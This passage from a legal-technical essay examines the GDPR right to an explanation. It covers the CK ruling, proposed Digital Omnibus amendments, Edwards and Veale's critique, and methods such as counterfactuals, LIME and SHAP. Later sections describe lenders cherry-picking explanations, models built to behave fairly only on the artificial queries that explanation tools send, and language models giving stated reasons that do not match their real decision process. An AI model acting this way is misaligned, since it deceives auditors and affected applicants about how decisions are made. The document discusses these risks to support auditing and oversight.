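Wachter and colleagues correctly argued that Article 22 does not list an explanation among its safeguards, and that a recital alone cannot create a right. But the Court based the right on Article 15, where they had found only a right to general information. They were also correct that any such right would be narrow, because the Court's ruling covers automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22(1) and does not address the many decisions in which software merely advises.

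The judgment supports Selbst and Powles most, because the Court used much the same argument from purpose as they had. Kaminski was right that the guidelines would matter, as were Casey, Farhangi and Vogl. The Court cited the guidelines on what makes information meaningful and on how much of an algorithm a company must reveal, but it did not follow the passage in which the regulators had denied that Article 15 required an explanation of a particular decision. Goodman and Flaxman were right that the GDPR would give people a right to an explanation. They had hoped the explanation could show whether a model treats minorities worse, but CK could still not know this after receiving everything the Court described.

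Partly automated decisions remain the largest gap. SCHUFA covers cases where a person nominally decides while relying heavily on the score, but not those where an employee gives the score some weight and adds reasons of her own, even if the score made the difference. Article 15 leaves a little room to argue that partly automated decisions are also covered, since it requires information about the logic "at least" in cases of automated decision-making under Article 22. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a separate right to an explanation for decisions based on certain high-risk systems.

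It is also unclear how anyone can check whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if a company could give false information without being found out, and the score CK received gave it good reason to worry. It asked whether CK must be able to verify the company's account. The Court replied that she can check her personal data under the ordinary right of access, but this would show only whether the company had her address right, not how it used it. The words "actually applied" make a false explanation unlawful, but detecting one may require the formula and other people's scores, which the company can ask to keep from her.

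An authority or court that receives this material could compare it with the explanation, as the Vienna court had suggested it should. But the Court of Justice described the task of the authority or court only as weighing rights and deciding how much CK may see. An authority that does only this might protect a genuine trade secret without noticing if the explanation is wrong.

The Court requires companies to provide all relevant information about the procedure and principles, but also to be "concise". These requirements conflict when the model is complicated, and a company could use brevity as an excuse to leave out a factor that would embarrass it. One sensible solution would be to give everyone a short answer and let those who want to contest the decision ask for more detail. The judgment does not prevent this, but it does not clearly entitle people to the longer answer.

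### The proposed amendments

Nine months after the judgment, the European Commission proposed changing several of the provisions behind it as part of the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 would say that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three grounds for automating a decision would stay the same, but AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning a general ban. The change could matter in borderline cases, where a court would no longer start from the view that the decision is prohibited.

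The Commission's proposal would change the exception for contracts more. At present, a phone operator might struggle to show that an automated decision is necessary if an employee could easily have looked at CK's application. Under the proposal, whether an employee could have done so would no longer matter. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

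The member states resisted some of this. In March 2026 EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. A draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions but includes the looser contract exception. Under its recitals, a company should choose the least intrusive automated method if several would work equally well.

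The May draft keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, and leaves the wording of Article 15 unchanged. The Court derived the right to an explanation largely from the right to contest, so its reasoning should still apply after these changes. The looser exception might even increase the number of people who can demand an explanation, because companies could lawfully automate more decisions.

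Controllers would still have to answer those people's requests, but the changes to Article 12, which affect this duty, are more worrying. Controllers can already refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or charge a fee for them. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the Commission wanted to extend this to people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. That could have been a serious problem for someone in CK's position, because a person who asks why a company refused her a contract may care much more about the contract than about data protection.

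The Council's May draft replaces this test with one that requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples include sending many nearly identical requests solely to harm the controller, and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Repeated requests would not automatically count as excessive. This is much better for people with an ordinary grievance, although a company might still accuse a determined complainant of bad faith and leave her to challenge the refusal.

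The draft also relaxes the Article 13 duty to notify people in simple, low-risk relationships, such as that between a craftsman and a client, but it does not extend this exemption to automated decisions. Where controllers must give notice, the recitals allow a "layered approach", in which people can move from a short notice to further information. This is close to the solution that the judgment on CK's case left open, but it concerns Article 13 notices, not Article 15 explanations.

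The member states announced their common position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking* (2026) by the campaign group noyb, which analysed them to see which members want to weaken privacy.

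Trade unions have a particular interest in how Parliament treats access requests. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. Under the Commission's wording, Uber could have argued that the drivers made these requests for a purpose other than protecting their data.

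## Why did Edwards and Veale think an explanation is often the wrong remedy?

CK asked for reasons, and in 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the company had to give them to her. Edwards and Veale had argued in 2017 that many other people harmed by software either could not claim an explanation or would have little use for one. They tested this argument on algorithmic "war stories", the widely reported cases behind much of the public's worry about machine learning. Some of their objections concern the wording of the GDPR, which courts can interpret and legislators can change, but the rest would apply to any right to an explanation, however well drafted.

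### Who could claim an explanation?

In 2013 Latanya Sweeney of Harvard published a study of the adverts Google placed beside searches for people's names. She searched for 2,184 racially associated names on two websites. Names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine brought up far more adverts with the word "arrest" than names associated with white people. On one of the sites, a name associated with black people was 25 percent more likely to come with an advert suggesting an arrest record. Sweeney ruled out criminal records as the cause, but she couldn't see inside Google's system, so she couldn't tell whether the fault lay with Google, the advertisers or society.

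Suppose someone called Jermaine had used the GDPR to ask Google why it showed this advert beside his name. Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. He would meet that condition because no human chose the advert, but he would also have to show that Google had made a "decision" about him. Machine-learning models mostly produce estimates, for example that someone is 75 percent more likely than average to belong to some group, and a person or another program then decides what to do. Edwards and Veale were unsure whether such an estimate was a decision about anyone in particular.

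The effect on Jermaine would also have to be legal or "similarly significant". An advert changes nobody's legal status, and he could ignore it or install an ad blocker. The legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave doubted that targeted advertising would ordinarily qualify, although EU regulators soon issued guidance that suggested otherwise. The GDPR has stricter rules for decisions based on sensitive data such as race, but to rely on them Jermaine would need to know that Google had used his race, and he might need an explanation to find that out. Google may also have used only ordinary data that together worked as a stand-in for race.

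In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software that American criminal courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. These risk scores fail the "solely" test because, at least nominally, they only advise a judge or another official. Edwards and Veale thought that most machine-learning systems with serious effects on people's lives worked this way. An official who follows every score can look just like one who thinks hard about each case, and it was unclear how little a human could contribute before the law would treat the decision as automated.

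Edwards and Veale were more hopeful about Article 15, the right of access. They thought it could cover explanations given after a decision, which Wachter and colleagues had denied, and perhaps partly automated decisions too. But a company could still object that an answer would reveal trade secrets. Edwards and Veale suspected that a similar exception in the 1995 directive was why so few people had used the earlier right.

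### What the Court changed

In CK's case the Court of Justice settled the question of timing and stopped companies from judging their own claims to trade secrecy.

In the SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court had already held that an estimate such as a credit score can itself be the "decision". It also found the effect on the applicant significant, because the German court had established that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

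"Solely" is still a separate condition. The Court's reasoning about credit scores could extend to a risk score that officials nearly always follow. That reasoning would not help a defendant whose judge often departs from the score, and in any case a separate EU directive covers data processing by the police and criminal justice authorities.

The two judgments concerned the refusal of a loan and of a phone contract. Both are much more serious than an advert that people can ignore, so Jermaine's claim would be almost as uncertain today as it was in 2017.

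People in Britain, where Edwards and Veale both worked, have less to gain from these rulings. Sargeant (2026) notes that British consumers are generally not entitled to reasons when a lender rejects them. Data protection law used to provide fallback protection when the decision was solely automated, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote those safeguards and moved British law in the opposite direction from the Court of Justice.

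### Rights without the word "solely"

Legislators can also write a broader right. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, a shorter article for a computer security magazine, described one that France had introduced in 2016. A person affected by an administrative decision "taken on the basis of" an algorithm can ask the public body for the rules and main characteristics of the processing. A decree of March 2017 lists what the body must disclose:

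- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it used and where they came from
- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to that person
- the operations the software carried out

The first item makes sense only if the law also covers decisions in which an official took part. The third calls for an explanation of the individual case, which Wachter and colleagues did not think the GDPR required. But the French right covers only public administration, with exceptions for areas such as defence, so it doesn't help someone refused by a bank. The weights may also be useless if people wouldn't recognise what the inputs represent.

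The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, was meanwhile revising its data protection treaty, Convention 108. One option in a draft was a right to an explanation of all automated decisions, without the limits of Article 22. A British bill already included a version of this right in its part on the intelligence services. Edwards and Veale called it one of the most advanced explanation rights in the world, but said national security exemptions meant nobody was ever likely to use it.

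### Would an explanation have helped?

The American retailer Target analysed its customers' purchases to identify those who were probably pregnant and send them offers. According to a magazine story that has since become an urban legend, a teenager received the offers before her father knew she was pregnant. A list of the purchases that had revealed her pregnancy would have been little comfort. She would presumably have preferred Target not to make the inference at all, or at least not to post offers based on it to her home.

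The claimant in *Google Spain* (2014), one of the few cases on algorithmic harm to reach the Court of Justice, did not ask for an explanation either. Google's top result for Mario Costeja González's name was an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid. He wanted the link removed, and the Court ruled in his favour. As far as Edwards and Veale could tell, he did not care why Google ranked the page so highly. They found the same pattern in European lawsuits over search suggestions that paired people's names with defamatory words.

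In all these cases an explanation might help the developers avoid repeating the mistake, but it would not repair the damage. Edwards and Veale concede that the cases may not be typical, and that an explanation may well help to overturn a wrongful refusal of credit, bail or welfare. This is a large concession because a lender can reverse a refusal, whereas Target cannot undo its disclosure to a father. Outrageous cases also make the news more often than ordinary refusals like CK's, so the war stories show that some people need a different remedy but are weak evidence of how many.

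### Harm to groups

Even if Google willingly and truthfully told Jermaine that people who searched for similar names had often clicked on the advert, he still wouldn't know that people searching for names associated with white people saw it less often. Sweeney discovered this by comparing many names, and a right to ask about himself wouldn't give Jermaine that comparison.

Edwards and Veale see a mismatch between the law and the harm. Data protection law grew out of human rights and gives rights to individuals, but machine learning sorts people into groups. A profile might compare someone with the others in the data, recording that she is 75 percent more likely to go to a music festival. Discrimination law does protect groups, but only those it lists, such as women or racial minorities. An employer's software might mark down applicants who use an old web browser, some of whom are applying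 from a public library because they can't afford a computer. These applicants are not a listed group, and they have no way of finding each other.

Edwards and Veale add that most bias is inadvertent, and that researchers can struggle to find it even with the whole dataset. People could learn more by pooling their explanations, but this is hard to organise. During a British general election, volunteers installed a browser tool called WhoTargetsMe to record the political adverts they saw on social media. They collected some useful evidence, but they did not represent voters as a whole, and their records missed most of the advertising.

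Lawsuits were also hard to combine, because in 2017 Britain and many EU countries had no general system of class actions. A 2020 EU directive now requires member states to let approved bodies sue on behalf of groups of consumers, including over breaches of the GDPR.

### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale's best-known argument is that a right to information can create the illusion of a remedy. They call this the transparency fallacy, by analogy with the failure of online consent.

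A website asks a visitor to accept its privacy policy by ticking a box. She can't negotiate the terms, she probably hasn't read them, and the company may change them later. In practice, her consent mainly gives the company legal cover for what it wanted to do anyway, although in theory it gives her control over her data.

Explanations could fail in the same way. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to obtain an explanation, work out what it means and use it against a company. Edwards and Veale thought even ordinary access requests took so much persistence that mainly journalists and insiders used them effectively. They also cited Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, to argue that someone may do all this work and still have no power to change anything. Meanwhile, the company can show it has complied with the law, and legislators may believe they have dealt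 with the problem.

The comparison with consent is inexact. Websites ask everyone for consent, usually when nothing has gone wrong and the visitor wants to do something else. People who ask for an explanation have often just lost something they wanted, so they have a much better reason to read it. But Edwards and Veale point out that even a determined and well-informed reader may not find enough in an explanation to act on.

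Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, makes a similar argument about the judgment in CK's case. Companies write their own explanations and have an interest in making them soothing. With some complex models, several contradictory explanations can seem to fit, so a company may be able to choose the most convenient one. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. He also expects companies to delay by claiming trade secrets, because the authorities that must assess those claims are already overwhelmed.

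Metikoš goes too far in places, since the judgment does not rule out disclosing a formula and makes a false explanation unlawful. But CK would struggle to prove that an explanation was false, and a right that depends on proof she can't obtain is close to what Edwards and Veale feared.

### Deleting data or taking it elsewhere

Because people like Costeja González wanted action rather than an explanation, Edwards and Veale looked for other rights in the GDPR. Article 17 lets people have their personal data erased in some cases, such as when the controller no longer needs it or has processed it unlawfully.

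Erasing one person's data from a company's files is fairly simple, but it hardly affects a model the company has already trained. Engineers design models to pick up patterns across many people and ignore the quirks of any one person. Edwards and Veale imagine a model that links data from fitness trackers to a rare illness. To break the link, most of the people with that pattern would have to find each other and withdraw their data together, which might mean revealing their illness. The company might then have to retrain the model at considerable expense. If it had already sold the model, it might at most have to tell the buyer about the request, and the buyer would not have to act on it.

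The right to data portability in Article 20 lets people take their data to another company, so someone who disliked how one company profiled her could in principle move to a competitor whose model she preferred. Edwards and Veale doubt that many would, given how few people switch banks or energy suppliers even to save money. A defendant can't switch to a court that uses a better risk score. EU regulators had also said that portability does not cover what a company infers about a person, which is often what she objects to most.

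Both rights again depend on individuals to act, so they share much of the weakness that Edwards and Veale found in explanations.

### Checking the system first

Edwards and Veale had higher hopes for the parts of the GDPR that apply before anyone has been harmed. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start, for instance by collecting only the data they need. Article 35 always requires an impact assessment when controllers systematically and extensively evaluate people by automated means and use the results to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This wording resembles that of Article 22 but leaves out "solely", so it can cover software that only advises an official.

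If the assessment shows that the risk would remain high, the controller must consult the supervisory authority before starting the processing. The authority can give advice or ban it. Edwards and Veale first described this as potentially very effective against unfair systems. A year later they were more cautious, and expected consultation mainly over very new technologies or new uses of old ones.

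Impact assessments also suit group harms better than individual explanations do, because the controller can examine how a system treats everyone. An early draft of the GDPR would have required an assessment wherever there was a risk of discrimination. Legislators moved discrimination to the recitals, but the regulators said in draft guidance that assessments may have to cover it anyway. However, the controller assesses itself and does not have to publish the result, and Edwards and Veale worried that the exercise could turn into form-filling.

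Article 42 encourages voluntary certification, in which an outside body confirms that a company meets a standard. The body could certify how engineers built a system, how well the system performs, or the whole organisation that uses it. Standards could differ between uses such as housing and tax fraud. Edwards and Veale compare this to a client who doesn't understand conveyancing but trusts a solicitor because of her degree and professional membership.

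But privacy seals have a bad record. Certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify, so a strict one may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. TrustE, a prominent American seal, had a history of overlooking members' serious breaches or punishing them lightly. It was one of the seals that vouched for companies under Safe Harbor, an agreement on sending data from the EU to the United States that the Court of Justice struck down in 2015.

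### Who would do the checking?

American scholars had proposed a "neutral data arbiter" to investigate complaints about automated systems, or an agency for algorithms modelled on the one that approves medicines. Edwards and Veale replied that Europe's supervisory authorities already filled this role and were struggling, with many short of money and technically trained staff. This is also a problem for Edwards and Veale's own proposals. If individuals lack the time and expertise to use explanations, passing the work to a regulator that lacks them too does not help much.

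Edwards and Veale therefore wanted civil society groups to share the work. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue on their behalf. It also allows member states to let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation, so a group could investigate a whole industry without waiting for a victim to notice a problem. The British government was unwilling to adopt this second provision, even though it already let some consumer organisations bring "super-complaints" on other subjects.

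Such groups would need access to models and data, and courts have been reluctant to order it. Edwards and Veale found no reported British case in which a court had made anyone disclose the source code of a decision-support system. In a 1993 Scottish dispute over compensation for land, the tribunal was troubled that nobody had shown how a computer had calculated one of the figures, but it gave the figure no weight rather than ask to see the workings.

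Edwards and Veale suggested secure depositories for models and their data, like the facilities where statistics offices let researchers study confidential records on computers with no network connection. Pasquale's reading rooms would have worked similarly, but he meant them for officials, while Edwards and Veale would also admit outside groups.

### What individual complaints can uncover

Kaminski reviewed *Slave to the Algorithm* in 2018 for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend recent work. She praised its account of the wider GDPR but criticised its "almost offhand dismissal" of individual transparency. Under the system Edwards and Veale favoured, companies largely assess and certify themselves, and she warned that they might end up controlling it without some public oversight. She was also surprised that the article did not discuss the right to correct inaccurate data, which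 is often what someone refused credit needs most.

Edwards and Veale wanted to keep individual rights. In the abstract of *Enslaving the Algorithm*, they give these rights "a firm place in the toolbox", a more favorable view than the title of their earlier article suggests.

The two cases that lowered the legal hurdles also support Kaminski's criticism. Each began when a company turned down one woman, and each led to rulings that affect far more people. A regulator who tested only the scoring model could easily have missed the misleading score CK received, because the fault lay in what the company told the customer.

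But these cases took years, and most people would not go to court over a phone contract worth €10 a month. We also do not know how many other customers received a misleading score, because CK's right to an explanation did not entitle her to find out.

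## What can be explained about a machine-learning decision?

Edwards and Veale doubted that explanations would help many people, but were more hopeful that engineers could produce them. Simple models need little explanation. Mostowy (2020), in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, gives the example of a straight line that predicts house prices from floor area, so anyone who knows the area can read off the predicted price. His other example is a neural network that recognises a single handwritten digit. It passes 784 inputs through two layers of 16 units to ten outputs, and training adjusts about 13,000 numbers in the network. Nobody can read a decision off that many numbers, so an explanation has to leave most of them out.

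### The model or the person

Edwards and Veale, too, separate explanations of a system from explanations of one person's case. They call the first kind model-centric, and it is the same for everyone. A lender giving such an explanation might say what it built the model to predict, whose records it used for training, which factors count most on average, and how often the model is wrong about different groups.

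A subject-centric explanation starts from one person's data. Someone refused a loan might learn which changes would have altered her result, which past borrowers she most resembles, what other people with the same result have in common, or how often the model is wrong about people like her. The data can also be invented, so a company that lets people try out the model can give such explanations before it makes any decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had assumed that a company could only describe the system before a decision.

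Explaining one case is easier than explaining the whole model because the number of possible cases grows so fast as variables are added. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant can combine in more than a million ways, and no short account covers them all. A short account may be able to cover the few combinations close to hers, but it can also leave her puzzled. Edwards and Veale describe an applicant who could reverse her refusal by either raising or lowering the same variable. She would probably want to know why the model refuses her but would accept her with a higher or lower value, which is a question about the whole model.

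Some inputs are hard to explain either way. LinkedIn has claimed to hold more than 100,000 variables on each user, and websites can record how long someone takes to click. An applicant who was told that she had clicked too slowly would have a true explanation but little idea how to interpret it.

### Opening the model or questioning it

There are also two ways to arrive at an explanation. Decompositional methods examine the model's parts, such as the weights in a regression, while pedagogical methods infer an explanation from the model's inputs and outputs. For example, an auditor could send a lender's system 1,000 invented applications, record its decisions, and explain them with a short rule about income and missed payments that reproduces most of them.

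The auditor in this example never sees the lender's formula, weights or training data, so the lender has less reason to object that an explanation would expose its trade secrets. Edwards and Veale suggested in a 2018 article that modelling slices of a secret system this way could be a useful middle ground. The protection isn't complete, because researchers have shown that someone with enough money can rebuild a model by querying it many times. Edwards and Veale reply that an explanation built around one person reveals only how the model treats similar people, so a competitor could copy only that part. A competitor who collected explanations from thousands of varied customers might be able to copy more of the model.

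The simpler model is also less accurate than the original. If it weren't, the company could use it instead. Simplifying tends to drop unusual cases first, much as a line of best fit misses outlying points. Edwards and Veale worry that people who ask for explanations often have unusual files, in which case the method would serve them worst. They had no data on whether this is true.

### What would have changed the result?

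Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a kind of subject-centric explanation that tells people what would have had to be different for the decision to change, without describing the model. In their example, a borrower was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The Court of Justice later suggested that a statement of this kind might be enough for CK.

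To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, as a list of numbers, and x′ is an altered version of that list. The trained model is f, so f(x′) is the score it would give the altered data, and y′ is the score she needs. The first part of the sum squares the gap between those two scores, so it is zero when x′ reaches the target. The second part, d(x, x′), is the distance between her real data and the altered data. λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how much missing the target counts relative to that distance. The program raises λ and searches again until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Training adjusts the model's weights, but this search keeps them fixed and changes the data instead.

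Pounds and years are not comparable, so someone has to decide how to measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each variable by its median absolute deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person is from the median, and adding up the results. Suppose this figure is £10,000 for income and four years for time at an address. A £15,000 pay rise then counts as 1.5 and two more years at the address as 0.5, so if either would secure the loan, the program picks the two years. Explanations found with this measure also tend to change only a few variables, which keeps them short.

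The choice of distance measure can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. It predicted a below-average result for a black student with an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. They asked what would have made the prediction average. With a simple distance measure, the answer was a grade average of 5.3 (outside the normal range), an exam score of 28.9, and being white. After they adjusted the measure for how widely each variable ranges, the answer was a grade average of 3.4, an exam score of 33.4, and being white.

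Both answers show that the prediction depended on race, but a counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have shown that race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals. They would use statistics about many decisions to find systematic bias.

### LIME and SHAP

Other methods estimate how much each input contributed to a result. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) names LIME and SHAP as the two that credit-scoring researchers mostly study. Both can work without access to the model's internals.

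Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The program makes many altered copies of a person's file and runs the model to score them. It then fits a simple weighted sum of a few inputs to those scores, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights might show that missed payments lowered an applicant's score while savings raised it. In one experiment, a model sorted online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". A simple sum cannot describe a model well if its scores rise and fall sharply near the applicant, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and reporting it to the user. The result can also depend on how wide a range around the original LIME uses. Wachter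 and colleagues drew a score curve for which a narrow and a wide range gave lines sloping in opposite directions.

SHAP divides the difference between a person's score and the average score among the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it from Shapley values, a method in game theory for sharing a payoff among the players who earned it. Suppose the average score is 600 and an applicant gets 580. The expected score would be 620 given only her income, and 570 given only her debts. Adding income first raises the expected score by 20, and adding debts then lowers it by 40. In the other order, debts lower it by 30 and income raises it by 10. SHAP averages the two orders, so income gets +15 and debts get −35, which accounts for the 20-point difference. With many inputs there are too many orders to calculate, so programs estimate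 the average. The result explains why she scored below average, but not what she would need to change.

### Nine credit cards

To show how awkward a model's behaviour can be, Pasquale imagines a scoring model that adds ten points for each of an applicant's first three credit cards, takes off ten for each of the next three, and adds ten for each of the three after that. The effects reverse for anyone who has lived at their main address for less than six months.

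| Credit cards | Points for a settled applicant | Points for a recent mover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −30 |
| 5 | 10 | −10 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | −10 |
| 9 | 30 | −30 |

A settled applicant with six cards would gain ten points by either getting another card or giving one up. A company could truthfully offer her either change as a counterfactual. If LIME fitted a straight line to the scores for five, six and seven cards, the line would be flat, and the number of cards would seem not to matter. A settled applicant with five cards would be told that each extra card lowers her score by ten points. That is true of the next card, but getting four more would raise her score by 20 points.

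Recent movers fare worse. An applicant with three cards who moved last month has −30 points. From an explanation based only on her cards, she might learn that she could get back to zero by cancelling all three or getting three more. That advice is accurate, but it leaves out the fact that would help her most, which is that if she did nothing, she would have 30 points once she had been at her address for six months.

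This example has two variables, and a diligent lender could explain both in a paragraph. Pasquale worries that machine learning may add hundreds or thousands more, each of which can change or reverse the effects of the others.

### When explanations disagree

Two models can make the same decision for different reasons. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained several kinds of model on 24 datasets and made 93,510 comparisons between the SHAP explanations of models that had made the same prediction. The study scored how similarly two models ranked the inputs, with 1 meaning an identical order. In 35.4 percent of comparisons, the score was below 0.5, which the study counted as substantial disagreement. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while models built from decision trees often disagreed with linear ones, which cannot represent one input changing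 the effect of another. In one example, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but one gives most weight to his earlier convictions and the other to his age.

Two equally accurate models can lead to different explanations of the same decision, and both explanations can be correct because each describes a different model. EU law requires a company to explain the procedure it "actually applied", so a lender only has to explain the model it used. But when a lender chooses between two such models, it also chooses which reasons its customers will hear.

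Explanation methods can also disagree about a single model. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that, on a German credit dataset, LIME's ten most important inputs included only six of the ten picked by the SHAP methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many such disagreements are not errors, because the methods calculate different things. For example, one may measure how the score responds to a tiny change in an input, and another how far the input moves the score from the average. An expert can check for this before calling a method unreliable, but a customer who receives a single list of reasons probably won't know that another method could have produced a different list.

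There is also some evidence that these explanations can be unstable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) applied LIME and SHAP to a neural network and found that both scored below 0.5 for robustness on two financial datasets, which the study treats as highly unstable. On a third dataset they scored about 18 and 14 percent, against 85 percent for DeepLIFT, which needs more access because it works through the network's internal calculations. But *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* ranked LIME as the most stable method it tested on the German data, where the models were based on decision trees. It therefore seems unwise to call any of these methods reliable or unreliable in general.

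*GRANITE* (2026) offers a partial solution. It traces disagreements to inputs that depend on each other or change each other's effects, and divides the data into regions where this happens less. In Pasquale's example, that would mean separate explanations for recent movers and settled applicants, which would remove the reversal. Settled applicants would still need to know that the effect changes after three cards and again after six.

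### Explanations that look innocent

The companies discussed so far have been honest, but Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a dishonest lender in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. The lender tells Alice, a refused applicant, that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest facts, so it should have given her the explanation about gender instead.

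Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch a lender misstating how it chose its counterfactuals. They trained a model on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, and generated ten counterfactuals for each person. Their fictional lender avoided any that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor who had the code could catch the lender from ten cases if it claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the person's real data. If it instead claimed to choose the one that changed the fewest facts, none of ten cases exposed it, and only eight of 100 did.

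In a larger test, Hinns and colleagues ran the software 200 times with different random starting points, explaining the same 500 cases each time. They compared runs that could change any fact with runs that could not change the sensitive ones. The restricted runs should have needed to change more facts, but in 25 of 100 comparisons they changed fewer on average. The random starting points affected the results more than the deception did, so an auditor could not reliably tell which runs were restricted. They conclude that rules fixing the method in advance would work better than trying to detect cheating afterwards.

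The study shows only that companies could do this. An auditor with access to the model can test it more directly by changing the recorded gender in thousands of files and counting how many decisions change, without reading any of the lender's explanations. This would miss a model that uses some other fact as a stand-in for gender, but she could also compare the results for women and men.

A company can also design a model to deceive explanation software. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial applicants, many of whom have combinations of facts that are rare among real people. A model can detect these combinations and decide those cases without bias, while discriminating against real applicants. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) recreated this trick with models that decided entirely on a protected characteristic but made a harmless input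 look most important. A new test called AXE scored the correct explanation above the false ones every time.

That is encouraging, but the 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports more general limits. Even when outsiders can see a model's predictions, a company can make an unfair model look fair if the auditor relies on explanations and does not inspect the model. The survey also describes a 2025 method that manipulates LIME so that auditors and the people affected see different neighbourhoods of the same model. This is a particular danger for tiered transparency, where someone would have to check that the explanations given to different audiences are consistent.

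### Reasons written by a language model

A lender may use a language model to turn a list of figures into a readable letter. The letter can be wrong even if the figures are right, for example if it adds a plausible reason that is not on the list. Researchers have begun to audit such texts, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) does so for credit risk. The check is fairly simple in principle, because an auditor can compare the letter with the figures it is meant to describe.

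Explaining a decision is harder when the language model also makes it. The model's stated reasons are also generated text, and they may sound convincing even if they don't describe what produced the result. An auditor can test them by changing the facts. If the stated reason for rejecting a job applicant is lack of experience, she can add ten years of experience and see whether the decision changes, then restore the original application and change only the name. If only the name makes a difference, the stated reason was false. One such test reveals little about the next applicant, so she would have to repeat it across many files.

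### Are some models unfit to use?

Some scholars and AI enthusiasts think the most complex models cannot be explained at all. As Pasquale describes their argument, a list of hundreds of inputs that each moved the score slightly would be no use to a borrower, and asking how the model came to treat her browsing habits as important might be like asking which neurons fired in a loan officer's brain. The comparison helps lenders less than it seems to, because US law requires a bank to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even though nobody expects it to describe its employees' neurons.

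Pasquale replies that the problem may be the model rather than the demand for an explanation. Freedom of expression may protect people who build inexplicable models, but nobody has a general right to decide other people's opportunities with them in a regulated industry. If a duty to explain drove such models out of lending, he would welcome it as a kind of industrial policy that favours decisions people can understand and contest. His milder answer is that the law could be read as requiring only meaningful information. LIME, or a tool that lets applicants try out changes, might supply enough.

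The main objection is that simpler models may make more mistakes. Lundberg and Lee observe that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. If a complex model judged one more applicant in every hundred correctly, a lender with 100,000 applicants would make 1,000 fewer mistakes. Some of the people it would otherwise have refused might gladly give up an explanation to get a loan. Pasquale's account of credit scoring supports this objection. He writes that the older, relatively transparent scores shut out tens of millions of people, often because they had too little credit history, and that many of them could easily have repaid. Machine learning might identify some of the people who would have repaid.

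The accuracy lost by banning opaque models depends on the kind of decision. For credit, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that studies over the past decade consistently rank large collections of decision trees above neural networks, and that these collections beat the much simpler logistic regression by a margin it calls "material but not overwhelming". Lenders might therefore lose little accuracy by giving up neural networks, but they would lose some if they could use only the simplest models. Collections of trees are also hard to interpret, so banning only neural networks would not solve the problem. A regulator could instead require a lender that wants to use an opaque model to show how many more applicants the model judges correctly than a simple one does, and whether they include the people with little credit history who are supposed to benefit.

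## How does Margot Kaminski join individual rights to oversight of whole systems?

Suppose a lender shows its regulator that an opaque model makes fewer mistakes than a simple one and treats women and men alike. The regulator might reasonably allow it, but an applicant who is refused a loan still won't know why and can't contest the decision. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) argues that such systems are hard to regulate partly because people disagree about why they want to regulate them. She sorts their reasons into instrumental, dignitary and justificatory concerns, and thinks no single kind of regulation can address all three.

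### Why regulate at all?

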